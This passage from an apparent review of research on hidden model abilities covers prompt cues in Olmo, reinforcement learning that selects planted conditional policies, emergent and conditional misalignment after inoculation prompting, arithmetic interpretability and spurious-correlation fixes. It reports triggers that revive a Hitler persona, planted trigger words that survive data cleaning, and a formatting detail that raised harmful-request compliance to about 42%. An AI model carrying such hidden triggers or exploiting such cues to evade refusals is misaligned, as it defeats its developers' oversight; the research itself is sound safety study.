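A more direct test swapped openings between the base model and the released reinforcement-learning model. The base model got 77.7% right when it continued openings written by the trained model. The trained model got only 43.7% right when it continued the base model's openings, barely more than the 41.7% that the base model scored alone.

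#### Controls for length and luck

The cue also made answers longer, from about 4,800 tokens on average to 6,700, and extra reasoning alone can raise accuracy. But some other openings produced answers about twice as long as the cue's, and these scored lower than answers with no cue. When the researchers cut off all answers at the same length, the cued answers did better at every limit from 1,000 tokens up. Without the cue, the model needed a majority vote over nine answers, and 6.7 times as many tokens, to match one cued answer.

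Repeated attempts also show how much the model could do without the cue. Given 16 tries at each MATH-500 problem, it found the right answer at least once on 94.0% of them without the cue and 95.4% with it. The cue barely changed how many problems it could solve in 16 tries, but made the model much more likely to succeed on a single try. A high score over 16 tries is weaker evidence of skill when lucky guesses are possible, since a 5% chance per try gives a 56% chance of at least one success.

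### Making "chicken" a cue

Olmo's developers trained it on a large amount of general text and then, in a stage called mid-training, on a smaller, more selected mixture. That mixture contains about 149,000 worked solutions written by other models, and 83% of them begin with "Okay". To test whether the word gets its effect from this link to worked solutions, Wang and colleagues repeated a tenth of mid-training on three versions of the data. The first was the original. The second replaced "okay" with "chicken" everywhere. The third also replaced the label "Question:" with "Okay," in a collection of short questions and answers.

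The table gives accuracy on MATH-500. The scores are lower than before because of the shorter training.

| Opening | Original data | "Okay" renamed "chicken" | "Okay" also moved to questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.8% | 23.3% | 26.7% |
| "Okay" | 31.9% | 38.3% | 0.2% |
| "Chicken" | 2.4% | 37.2% | 40.1% |

With the original data, the opening "Chicken" made the model invent problems about chicken nuggets, but after the renaming it led to worked solutions. The rise from 2.4% to 37.2% overstates how much "Chicken" came to help, because the 2.4% reflects the harm done by an irrelevant word. With the renamed data, the gain over using no opening was 13.9 points. In a repeat with the full mid-training data, it was 18.7 points (58.2% to 76.9%).

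"Okay" kept its effect after the renaming, probably because it had already helped before mid-training. It lost the effect only when the new data linked it to something else. The model then scored 0.2% with "Okay", writing a new question instead of answering the one it had. That score is weak evidence about the model's skill, since the same model scored 40.1% with "Chicken".

Instructions can work in a similar way. When the researchers replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose" in the training data, accuracy with the instruction "Think duck duck goose" rose from 6.4% to 16.5%, slightly above the 14.9% for "Think step by step". A phrase that describes no method of reasoning can therefore work as well as one that does, at least in a model with such low accuracy.

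### When training selects one behaviour over another

Further training may change which of a model's existing behaviours it uses without changing the behaviours themselves. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built small models to show this in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*. A *policy* here is a rule for responding to prompts, and a *conditional* policy behaves differently in different situations.

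The researchers took easy multiple-choice science questions and put either "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B" in front of each. Then they fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B on answers from two invented characters. Alice answers correctly after prefix A and refuses after prefix B, while Bob does the reverse. Each character gives their name first, so the researchers could see which policy the model was using. After fine-tuning, the model used each policy about half the time.

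Reinforcement learning then rewarded the model for each correct answer, using prefix A only. The probability of answering as Alice rose to almost 1. Accuracy after prefix A rose from 40% to 63%, close to the original model's 65%, while accuracy after prefix B fell from 40% to zero. The questions were the same for both prefixes, so the model had not lost the ability to answer them. Training with prefix B produced the opposite result.

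The researchers' simplified theory explains why. Suppose the policies are fixed and training can change only their weights, w₁, w₂ and so on, which add up to 1. The expected reward is R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + ..., where rᵢ is the average reward of policy i on the training questions. If each weight comes from an adjustable score through the usual softmax formula, gradient ascent changes that score at the rate

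wᵢ(rᵢ − R)

A policy therefore gains weight relative to the others when it does better than average. If Alice gets 60% right after prefix A, Bob gets none right, and both have a weight of 0.5, then R is 0.3. Alice's score rises at a rate of 0.15 and Bob's falls at the same rate. Alice keeps gaining weight until she has almost all of it. The formula doesn't depend on what Alice does after prefix B, because that prefix never appears in this stage of training.

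In this example, accuracy should double from 30% to 60%. A preliminary experiment that sampled answers in proportion to their probability produced this result. The main experiment started at 40% because it always took the model's most likely answer, which magnified small imbalances between the characters.

The effect also appeared in models with up to 27 billion parameters, and when two different sets of questions replaced the prefixes. In one variation, the unhelpful character gave the letter after the correct one instead of refusing. A model can do this reliably only if it can find the correct answer, so its wrong answers would be evidence of the skill. In another variation, the prefixes were years. Training on questions marked 2025 and then 2026 improved accuracy for those years but left accuracy for 2027 at zero. The zero was partly a result of the setup, because none of the policies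 answered questions marked 2027.

Barzdukas and colleagues planted both the triggers and the refusals, so their experiments show that training can select behaviours this way, but not how often it does so in ordinary models. The results with Olmo are less artificial, and reinforcement learning again mainly made an existing behaviour more likely.

### Fixed prompts can distort studies of generalisation

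Researchers often fine-tune a model with the same instruction or format in every example, then test it with a different one. If the trained behaviour appears less often in the test, the training may have had little effect, or the model may have learned the behaviour only for prompts like those in training. Researchers can't tell which happened if they test only with the new prompt.

This matters for research on *emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as giving risky advice, makes it behave badly in other ways. One countermeasure, *inoculation prompting*, adds an instruction to the training examples that asks for the bad behaviour. Developers leave the instruction out after training, hoping the behaviour will disappear with it.

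*Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that the behaviour can return when a prompt resembles the training instruction. In one experiment, a model trained to adopt a Hitler persona could return to it even when the prompt was "Never adopt any unexpected characters". Seemingly unrelated prompts that shared a few words with the training instruction could also bring the persona back. The paper also discusses an earlier report that inoculation prompting reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90%. The tests behind that figure did not include the training instruction, so they could not reveal behaviour that depended on it.

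To show that fine-tuning created such a trigger, researchers need to try the same prompts before fine-tuning. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) does this with prompts that mention a quarantine. Before fine-tuning on risky advice, the model behaved badly at the same rate, at most 2%, on an ordinary prompt and on three prompts with such cues, so the cues did not simply instruct it to behave badly. After fine-tuning, every cue raised the rate.

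The same problem affects measurements of skill. Wang and colleagues trained Olmo-3-32B by reinforcement learning with one prompt, and its MATH-500 accuracy with that prompt rose from 69.8% to 89.7%. With another prompt, which asked for the final answer in a box, accuracy rose only from 46.0% to 54.3%. A researcher who used only the second prompt would conclude that training had achieved little. But with that prompt, the trained model's accuracy rose to 92.4% when its answers were started with the "Okay" cue, and the untrained model's rose to 91.5% when its answers were started with a blank line.

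A better design trains models with and without an added instruction, then tests each model on prompts with and without it. Suppose a model trained without the instruction behaves badly on 40% of ordinary prompts. A second model, trained with the instruction, behaves badly on 5% of ordinary prompts but on 40% of prompts that contain the instruction. Testing only on ordinary prompts would suggest a reduction of 35 percentage points, but the full comparison shows that the bad behaviour now depends largely on whether the instruction is present. Training a third model with an irrelevant sentence in place of the instruction would show how much of the reduction comes from having any fixed text in the training data.

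### Does a failure show that the skill is missing?

*Deflating Deflationism* sets out the usual argument from failure in order to criticise it:

1. If a model has an ability, it should do well on every type of task for which that ability is enough.
2. The model fails a task of this type.
3. We should therefore be less confident that it has the ability.

The second step is the hardest to establish, because few tasks require only one ability. Counting the letter "r" in "strawberry" also requires access to the letters, and a model may receive the word as three tokens. People can also fail a question despite having the knowledge it requires. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people who know the story is about Noah still answer "two" without noticing the error.

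Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, describe three kinds of factor that can hide an ability:

- **Extra demands of the task.** Models often do better at giving "every child has studied" a higher probability than "every child have studied" than at stating which sentence is better.
- **Too little computation.** One experimental model chose the wrong word to complete a sentence after a few internal steps and the right one after more.
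- **Interference.** A small network had learned a general method for a kind of addition, but answers it had memorised earlier still got in the way.

Olmo's immediate wrong answers fit the second kind, since the opening determined whether the model did any working.

The obvious objection is that anyone can blame a failure on a cue that nobody has found yet, so no result could count against the claim that the model has the skill.

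Under Millière and Rathkopf's criterion, a factor can excuse a model's failure only if it lowers performance and is independent of the ability in question. The first condition makes an excuse testable, because performance should recover when the experimenter removes the factor. In one study of deeply nested sentences, people did better than language models, but the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When another researcher gave models a few examples, the models did as well as people or better, as we would expect if lack of preparation had lowered their scores.

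The second condition is harder to apply. Models do worse on analogies between strings of letters when the experimenter shuffles the alphabet. Defenders of the models blame the need to count positions in the new alphabet. If they are right, models should recover when they can count with a computer program, but a critic may reply that keeping track of positions is part of solving the analogy. People have to do it too, although it may hinder them less. To settle this, researchers have to decide what the skill includes, and they should do so before the test.

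Defenders also have to accept that failures are some evidence against a skill. *Deflating Deflationism* grants that a sufficiently catastrophic pattern of errors could be strong evidence against an ability. The strength of that evidence depends on whether the errors have separate causes. Suppose we start out 50% confident that a model has a skill. A model with the skill fails a given test 30% of the time for other reasons, and one without it fails 95% of the time. A single failure lowers our confidence to 24%, and five independent failures lower it to 0.3%. But if all five tests use the same format, one missing cue could cause all five failures, and the last four may add little evidence to the first.

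An isolated failure is therefore evidence against a skill, but rarely enough to rule it out.

The Olmo case also shows that "has the skill" can be ambiguous. By the criterion in the first section, the model falls short without the cue, because changing the opening changes its answers to the same problem. Wang and colleagues distinguish between what a model can do and what it is likely to do. Someone who will use the model without the cue should expect 42%, while someone who wants to know what others could get out of it should plan for at least 78%.

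### Telling the two cases apart

#### Supplying the cue on unfamiliar problems

To test whether a cue switches on a skill or replaces it, an experimenter can keep the cue fixed and give the model new problems with different answers. If the cue switches on a skill, accuracy should rise. If it replaces the skill, the fixed cue should push the model towards the same answer every time, and accuracy should be near chance. Olmo passed this test when a cue chosen using mathematics problems also improved its programming. Changing the numbers in a problem so that the right answer changes also helps to rule out a remembered solution.

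A cue can show that a model already has a skill only if the cue doesn't supply part of that skill. A hint that names the right formula may raise accuracy by supplying something the model lacked. Using the same text for every problem prevents hints about particular answers, but a long fixed text could still convey a method. Two uninformative tokens are much less likely to do so.

#### Trying other cues

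If several unrelated cues can switch on a skill, the skill probably isn't just a response to one of them. In Olmo after the shortened training on the original data, "Okay", "Alright" and "Hmm" all scored 30% to 32%, although "Hmm" opened only 13 of the worked solutions in that data. In a control test on the fully trained base model, answers opening with five different random pairs of tokens scored between 27% and 42%, no better than answers with no cue, so disturbing the start of the answer wasn't enough to switch on the skill.

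Small details can decide whether a cue works. Without "Okay", the score was 38%. Starting the first or second paragraph of an answer with "Okay" raised it to between 69% and 71%, but starting a later paragraph with it lowered the score to between 23% and 30%. Olmo gave harmful responses to 0.2% of harmful requests when "Okay" came after a full stop and a blank line, and to about 42% when it came after a space. Both versions worked well for mathematics.

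Failing to find a working cue is therefore weak evidence that the skill is missing, though the evidence gets stronger as the search widens. For Llama 3.1 8B, no opening that the researchers tried raised accuracy above 2%. But the grading program could not find a final answer in 94% of the responses Llama gave without a cue. With four worked examples in the prompt, Llama scored 18.7%, and adding the cues lowered its score. Llama could do better than the first result suggested, but the second still gives no sign of a hidden ability like Olmo's.

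#### Checking whether a little training restores performance

If a model has the skill, a little training may be enough to make it use the skill without the cue. Wang and colleagues changed a single matrix in the last layer of Olmo to make the "Okay" opening more likely. They calculated the change from 10 problems, without using the solutions, and increased it until the opening had an average probability of 95% on those problems. The changed model was then nearly as accurate as the original model given the cue. Ten problems without solutions could hardly have taught the model mathematics, so the result is strong evidence that it already had the ability.

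Training that includes correct answers is harder to interpret, because it may teach the skill instead of switching on one the model already has. To help tell the difference, experimenters can give the same training to a similar model known to lack the skill. If both models improve equally, the training probably taught them something new. Experimenters should also test types of problem that were not in the training examples.

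A failure to recover is less informative. In Barzdukas and colleagues' experiment, training with prefix A lowered accuracy with prefix B to zero, although the model could still answer the questions. The test after training should therefore include both the training prompt and the one on which the model originally failed.

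## Evidence from inside the network

Models with the same test score may follow different rules, and looking inside them can help predict how each will do on untested questions. Most of this research uses arithmetic, where the correct procedures are known and new problems are easy to generate.

### Activation patching

*Activation patching* replaces part of a network's activity with activity from another input, to find out whether that part affects the answer. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, used it to study how Llama 3 8B and three other language models do simple arithmetic. One of their examples is "226 − 68 =", and the method works as follows:

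1. Run the model on a different problem, such as "21 + 17 =", and save its activations.
2. Run the model on "226 − 68 =", but replace the activations of one part, such as one layer's neurons at the last token, with the saved ones.
3. Let the rest of the network run normally, and record how the probabilities of the two answers, 158 and 38, have changed.
4. Repeat this for every part and token position, and average over many pairs of problems.

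The size of the effect is the average of two relative changes, (P\*(38) − P(38))/P(38) and (P(158) − P\*(158))/P\*(158), where P is the probability of an answer before patching and P\* is its probability after. If patching raises the probability of 38 from 1% to 3% and lowers that of 158 from 80% to 40%, the relative changes are 2 and 1, so the effect is 1.5.

In Llama 3 8B, a few attention heads copied the two numbers and the operator to the last token, where neurons in the middle and later layers produced the answer. To check that they had found the important parts, the researchers replaced the activity of every other part with its average over all arithmetic problems. The remaining parts, called a *circuit*, kept 96% of the model's performance, measured by the score given to the right answer.

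### Information that is present but not used

Linear probes could also read the answer at the last token from layer 16 onwards. But a model doesn't necessarily use the information a probe can read, which may be a by-product of some other computation. To test whether the model uses that information, an experimenter has to change it and leave everything else alone. Macar and colleagues did this when they returned Gemma's gate features to their normal levels.

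*Distributed alignment search* is a method for making such a change. It learns a small set of directions R in the activations that seem to carry the information, then swaps only the part of the activations that lies along them:

h_new = h + R(Rᵀh_other − Rᵀh)

Here h is the model's activations on the current problem and h_other its activations on another one.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) used this method to study how Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model represents the months in a circle, which a probe can read from the activations at the month's name. But it does not seem to answer by moving round the circle, because the answer emerged at the last token around layer 18, and the circle could not be found there reliably until layers 22 to 25.

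The model answered a question about months by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February. When the researchers swapped activations from "6 + 8 =" into a months question, the model answered February about as often as it normally gets such questions right. When they swapped activations from the original months question into an addition problem, it answered 14, or sometimes 114, in over 60% of cases.

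A probe may be unable to read a pattern that researchers can see in a network. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examines the vectors that language models use to represent numbers, which contain patterns that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. The same patterns appear in a count of how often each number occurs in the training text, though some researchers had taken them as a sign that the models had learned how numbers work.

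The researchers trained linear probes to read a number's last digit from its vector. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, the probe scored 85 for a transformer, the usual kind of language model. It scored at chance for an LSTM, an older kind of network, even though the LSTM's repeating pattern was stronger than the transformer's.

An experiment can also miss information that a model does use. Gemma 4 12B writes numbers one digit at a time. In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) found 22 directions that control its answers to addition and subtraction problems. Of these, 13 have no direct connection to the choice of the next digit. When they swapped in another number with the same first digit along these 13 directions, the model still wrote that digit, but in 77.6% of cases the second digit changed to match the new number. An experimenter who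 looked only at the first digit would have concluded that the model ignored this information.

### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin and colleagues found that the arithmetic circuit needed only about 200 neurons in each of the middle and later layers, or 1.5% of them. When one of these neurons is active, it adds a fixed vector to the layer's output, which can raise the scores of particular numbers. Many of the neurons respond to simple patterns:

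- a number or the result lies in a certain range, such as 150 to 180
- a number or the result leaves a certain remainder, such as 2 when divided by 5
- a number or the result has a certain digit in a certain place
- the two numbers in the problem are the same

Nikankin and colleagues call this collection a "bag of heuristics". An automatic procedure matched 91% of the 3,200 neurons for each operation to at least one pattern, but the threshold for a match was generous for common patterns. For example, half of all problems have an even first number. A neuron matched this pattern if 60% of the problems in the half that activated it most had an even first number. A neuron with no preference would reach about 50%.

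#### One addition problem

The researchers list four of Llama 3 8B's addition neurons as examples, and the problem 97 + 167 = 264 fits the patterns of all four. A neuron in layer 16 responds when the first number is at most 100. One in layer 17 responds to numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 5, as both 97 and 167 do. Neurons like these two mostly pass information to later layers. The other two are in the last layer, where one responds to results from 240 to 270 and the other to results with a 6 in the tens place.

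Since both numbers leave a remainder of 2, the sum must leave a remainder of 4. Both numbers are also odd, so the sum must be even. In a simplified version of the model, each of four patterns adds one point to every number that fits it:

| Candidate | From 240 to 270 | Tens digit is 6 | Remainder of 4 | Even | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 264 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 269 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
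| 254 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 164 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 263 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Many numbers fit each pattern, but only 264 fits all four. Without the pattern for even numbers, 264 would tie with 269. When Feucht and colleagues removed two neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that track whether a sum is odd or even, the model similarly gave more probability to neighbouring numbers, such as an odd number when the answer was even.

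These patterns differ from the cues in earlier sections because they depend on the numbers in the problem, which determine the correct answer. Neurons that respond to those numbers are therefore using the core feature, although each uses only part of it. If 97 became 98, the patterns would change and so would the answer. A model that relied on the layout of the question could give the same answer as before, because the layout would be unchanged.

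#### Testing whether the neurons matter

To test whether the neurons contribute to the answers, Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons for one pattern at a time. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, on problems that fit the pattern, and by less on other problems. They then chose which neurons to switch off separately for each problem. Switching off neurons whose patterns fit the problem lowered accuracy much more than switching off the same number of neurons for other patterns.

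In a comparison of 50 right and 50 wrong answers, the problems the model got wrong fitted the patterns of slightly more neurons on average, but those neurons gave the right answer less support in total. The mistakes therefore did not come from a lack of relevant neurons.

### A general procedure in a small network

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) recovered a complete procedure from the weights of a small transformer. They trained it on addition modulo 113, which means adding two numbers from 0 to 112 and subtracting 113 if the sum is 113 or more. Hours on a clock add in a similar way, so six hours after eight o'clock is two o'clock.

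The training data contained 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon got all of these right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the remaining pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this late jump from memorising to generalising *grokking*.

The network had learned to turn addition into rotation:

1. It represents each number a as an angle wa, using cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number.
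2. It combines the two numbers with the identity cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and with a similar one for the sine.
3. It gives each possible answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is right.
4. It adds up these scores for five values of k: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

With only one value of k, the right answer would score barely higher than some wrong answers. For example, when k = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, and the right answer scores 1. When k = 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.99, so the total score clearly separates the two.

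When the researchers removed the five frequencies that correspond to these values of k, the network's performance fell to chance. Removing the other 95% of frequencies slightly improved performance. A formula based on those five frequencies explained 95% of the variation in the network's output scores.

The internal measurements also showed the procedure developing while accuracy on new pairs was still low. Accuracy jumped later, as weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training, removed the memorised answers. Someone who looked only at test accuracy would have thought the network was making no progress.

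### How later studies changed the picture

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, argue that ordinary language models also add by rotation. They studied three models, two of which Nikankin and colleagues had also used. The models represented each number as a position on a line combined with positions on circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers.

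To test whether GPT-J uses this representation, Kantamneni and Tegmark changed the first number in a problem and patched in activations for the original number. The real activations raised the score of the original answer by 8.34, and a version rebuilt from only the line and circles raised it by 7.21. This is strong evidence that GPT-J uses the representation. But they could not isolate the step that combines the two numbers, and that step would show whether the model uses rotation or a collection of separate rules.

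Feucht and colleagues came closer to identifying that step. They found 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B that compute sums. Switching them off cut addition accuracy from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in that layer lowered it only to 86%. The neurons form groups, and each group computes the sum's position on a circle of a different size. The model uses many of the same neurons for months, weekdays and hours.

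These results revise the "bag of heuristics" account more than they contradict it. A neuron that responds to sums with a certain remainder when divided by 5 can also belong to a group that computes on a circle of size 5. But each group does part of the computation, and the groups are used in several tasks, so they are more organised than the word "bag" suggests.

The same neurons also seem to work on problems written in different forms. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, found neurons in three Llama models that contribute to arithmetic in symbols, word problems and Python code. The smallest model still got only 21% of multiplication problems right in symbols, compared with 73% in code, so code may bring out an ability that symbols do not.

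Naganna and colleagues took problems that a model solved as code or in words but failed in symbols, and copied the activations of the neurons shared across these formats from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions and 80% to 85% of the failed multiplications. Copying the activations of randomly chosen neurons corrected almost none. The researchers conclude that most of the failures came from how the shared neurons were activated, not from a different circuit. But many of these neurons directly favour particular results, so copying their activations may simply have supplied the answer.

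The account based on circles may not apply to every model. Using only the directions that best matched the repeating patterns, Juan and colleagues reproduced 84% of the effect of swapping numbers in Llama 3.1 8B, but only 23% in Gemma 4 12B.

They also compared how Gemma handles problems in text and in images. Directions learned from one form had only 53% of the expected effect on the same operation in the other. Rotating and rescaling them raised this to 91%, so the two forms share a structure, but it is oriented and scaled differently in the activations. Common similarity measures can't detect this difference because rotating one set of activations doesn't change their result.

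### When many narrow rules amount to a skill

Suppose a model adds three-digit numbers correctly by using thousands of narrow rules. Whether it has the skill of adding them depends on what a skill requires.

On one view, a model has a skill if its rules cover all the relevant cases, no matter how many rules that takes. Gaps in the rules count against the skill. A child who has memorized the multiplication table can multiply single digits, even if each answer is a separate memory. This view fits the criterion for skill in the first section, which concerns what a model would answer and leaves the mechanism open. It also resembles functionalism, the view in the philosophy of mind that a mental state is defined by the role it plays, whatever it is made of.

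The other view is that a skill requires using the same procedure across cases. A test covers only some cases, and success on those is a poor reason to expect success on the rest unless something connects them. A table of answers for adding two numbers below 100 needs 10,000 entries, and one for numbers below 1,000 needs a million. Someone who adds column by column needs only the 100 sums of two digits and a rule for carrying to add numbers of any length.

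*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito et al., 2026) makes a related argument about Centaur, a language model trained to predict people's choices in psychological experiments. The paper points out that systems that work in many different ways inside can produce the same outputs, and it calls inferring humanlike mechanisms from humanlike performance an "ascription fallacy". On one of the experiments, other language models given only a description of the task came close to Centaur's results. The argument shows why matching answers are weak evidence of a shared mechanism. It concerns resemblance to people, so it doesn't show that a skill needs a single procedure.

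The two kinds of mechanism lead to different predictions:

| Test | Separate narrow rules | Common procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Cases missing from the training data | Failures where no rule applies | Success, if the procedure accepts the input |
| Longer problems | A sharp drop beyond the lengths the rules cover | A gradual decline if each step can go wrong |
| Switching off one part | Errors mainly in the cases that part covers | Errors in every case that needs that step |
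| Further training on a few cases | Improvement mainly on similar cases | Improvement on all cases that use the corrected step |

Lower accuracy on longer problems does not rule out that a model has learned a procedure. If a model gets each digit right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get about 90% of 10-digit sums right, 82% of 20-digit sums and 67% of 40-digit sums. A model that has learned separate rules instead of one procedure might do well up to 12 digits and then fail almost completely.

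Experiments that switch off neurons give mixed results. Nikankin and colleagues found that switching off the neurons for one pattern did the most damage on problems that fit that pattern, as we would expect if the model uses separate rules. But Feucht and colleagues found a small group of neurons that several tasks depend on, which fits with the tasks sharing a procedure.

Narrow rules can also form a procedure if the model always combines them in the same way. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that networks learn modular addition this way. Each neuron responds to a regularly spaced set of possible answers, and the right answer is where the sets overlap. In their example of exact overlap, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder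 of 10 when divided by 13. Seven detectors for the first remainder and thirteen for the second can therefore distinguish 91 answers.

The number of rules is therefore a poor guide to whether a model has a skill. It matters more whether the rules combine to give right answers in cases that none of them was learned from. For a small, closed task, researchers can settle this by testing every case, as Nanda and colleagues could with 12,769 pairs. They cannot test every case of addition of any length, but if the model uses the same procedure across cases, they have a reason to expect success beyond the ones they tested. Such a procedure still has limits. For example, Nanda and colleagues' network could not add modulo 114 without further training.

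### The limits of internal evidence in large models

Researchers may miss a procedure that a network does use because they are analyzing the network in the wrong terms. For example, networks that had learned modular multiplication seemed to use a messy mixture of all frequencies. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), they looked that way because researchers had used a form of Fourier analysis suited to addition. A form suited to multiplication revealed a simple method that turns multiplication into addition, much as logarithms do.

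Human choices also affect what researchers find in language models. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that they defined the patterns by looking for ones people could recognise. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) instead derives several possible rules from the task, including the correct one, and tests which best predicts the model's answers and its response to interventions. This method compares shortcuts fairly with the correct rule, but it can only test rules that someone has thought of.

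Interventions can mislead as well. Switching off a part may make it seem less important than it is if other parts compensate, as happened when Fomin removed 14 features from a detector of malicious prompts. A forced change may also put the network in a state that never occurs in normal use. Feucht and colleagues had to make the signal ten times stronger than usual to steer the model towards a different sum, and they suggest that these features alone may not fully control the answer.

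Most of these studies also select cases that are easier to analyse. Nikankin and colleagues mapped the mechanisms using only problems that the models answered correctly, as did Juan and colleagues, so their maps are less informative about failures. The Llama studies used numbers that the model reads and writes as single tokens, and Nikankin and colleagues warn that models handling each digit separately may work differently. Juan and colleagues studied such a model, but they turned off its written reasoning. When a model reasons in text before it answers, each token it writes becomes input for the next, so the mechanism behind one token is only a small part of how it reaches the answer.

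## Whether retraining teaches the skill or only weakens the cue

Developers who find that a model relies on a cue usually retrain it. Retraining may teach the model to use the core feature, or it may only weaken the cue's influence. Misleading cues do less harm in either case, but a model that only gives the cue less weight is no better at the task.

The main methods differ in what they change and in how much developers need to know about the cue. Several use a validation set, which is labelled data set aside for choosing settings.

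| Method | What it changes | What developers need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing or editing the data | The training examples | Which feature is the cue and how to vary it |
| GroupDRO | The weight of each group of examples | The cue's value in every training example |
| Just Train Twice | The weight of examples that a first model got wrong | The cue's value in a validation set |
| Last-layer retraining | The last layer of the network | Usually the cue's value in a small balanced set |
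| Consistency training | The model's response when a cue is present | How to add the cue to a prompt |

### Breaking the correlation in the data

A cue stops being useful when it no longer correlates with the label in the training data. PEEL breaks the correlation by editing images, and Devbunova's paired training of probes broke it by adding the missing combinations of source and format. Developers can also discard examples until every combination of cue and label is equally common, but this may leave very few. For example, if a set has 1,000 images, half from each class, and the cue agrees with the label in 98% of them, the two smallest groups have 10 images each, so a balanced set contains only 40.

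Cleaning the data without targeting the cue is less reliable. In *When Efficiency Enables Shortcuts*, Mateos Salles (2026) planted words in the training texts for one label, then tried to remove them by paraphrasing the texts or correcting their grammar. Neither method removed them reliably, and enough survived to control the predictions of models fine-tuned on the cleaned texts.

### Giving more weight to counterexamples

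Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so a small group of examples has little influence. GroupDRO (group distributionally robust optimization) minimises the loss on the worst group instead. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, applied it to large networks, with one group for each combination of cue and label. The method looks for the parameters θ that minimise

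max over g of L_g(θ)

where L_g(θ) is the average loss in group g. In the Waterbirds dataset, only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. If the loss is 2 on these images and 0.1 on all the others, the average loss is only 0.12, but GroupDRO's objective is 2. Training then concentrates on waterbirds on land until another group becomes the worst.

This objective isn't enough on its own, because a large network can memorise its training examples. The training loss then approaches zero in every group, but the network may still fail on new examples from the small groups. On the CelebA task of recognising blond hair, GroupDRO and ordinary training both had a worst-group accuracy of 41.1% on test images. With a much stronger penalty on large weights, which prevented the network from fitting every training example, GroupDRO's accuracy rose to 86.7% and ordinary training's fell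 to 37.8%.

GroupDRO also protects only against changes in how common the groups are. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports that when the images within CelebA's minority group changed between training and testing, GroupDRO's worst-group accuracy was 59.8%, compared with 89.3% on the original test. Its average accuracy stayed at about 92%.

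Labelling the cue in every training example takes a lot of work. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) avoided this by training a first model briefly, then repeating the examples it got wrong many times in the data for a second model. Averaged over four datasets, this closed 75% of the gap in worst-group accuracy between ordinary training and GroupDRO.

Researchers using this method still need cue labels in a validation set to choose how long to train the first model and how many times to repeat the examples that model got wrong. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) notes that all the methods it compares use group labels to select the final model, although some use none during training.

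### Retraining only the last layer

A network may fail because it never learned the core feature, or because it learned the feature but gives the cue more weight. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, separated these possibilities by testing bird classifiers on ordinary images and on images with a plain grey background. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

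| Training images in which the background matches the bird | Ordinary backgrounds | Grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

The networks could recognise the birds almost equally well in all three cases, so the failures came from the weight they gave to the background. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore retrained only the last layer, on a small dataset in which every combination of bird and background was equally common. This matched or beat the best existing methods on standard benchmarks with far less computation.

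These bird classifiers had already trained on ImageNet, which may be where they learned to recognise birds. The researchers also trained networks from scratch on images that paired a handwritten digit (the cue) with a second picture. When the digit always agreed with the label, worst-group accuracy was zero. Training a new last layer could still recover the core feature when the second picture showed another digit or a piece of clothing. It was much less successful when the network had to tell cars from trucks, where the core feature was far more complex than the cue.

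Most of the benefit of last-layer retraining comes from the balanced data. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) found a large gain over ordinary training when the new data were better balanced across groups than the old, but no gain when the balance was the same. Some earlier work had found that retraining helped even with unbalanced data.

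### Correction with very few counterexamples

Published results often come from datasets with hundreds of counterexamples. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) tested five methods with far fewer. Most of its datasets had 800 training images, 8 of them in the smallest group, and 200 validation images, 2 of them in the smallest group.

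The table gives worst-group accuracy for three of the methods on datasets in which the cue agreed with the label 98% of the time. The last column is for Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD), in which an image generator changes each picture until the classifier changes its answer. If a teacher judges that the right answer hasn't changed, the edited picture is added to the training data with its original label.

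| Task and cue | Uncorrected | Last-layer retraining | GroupDRO | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
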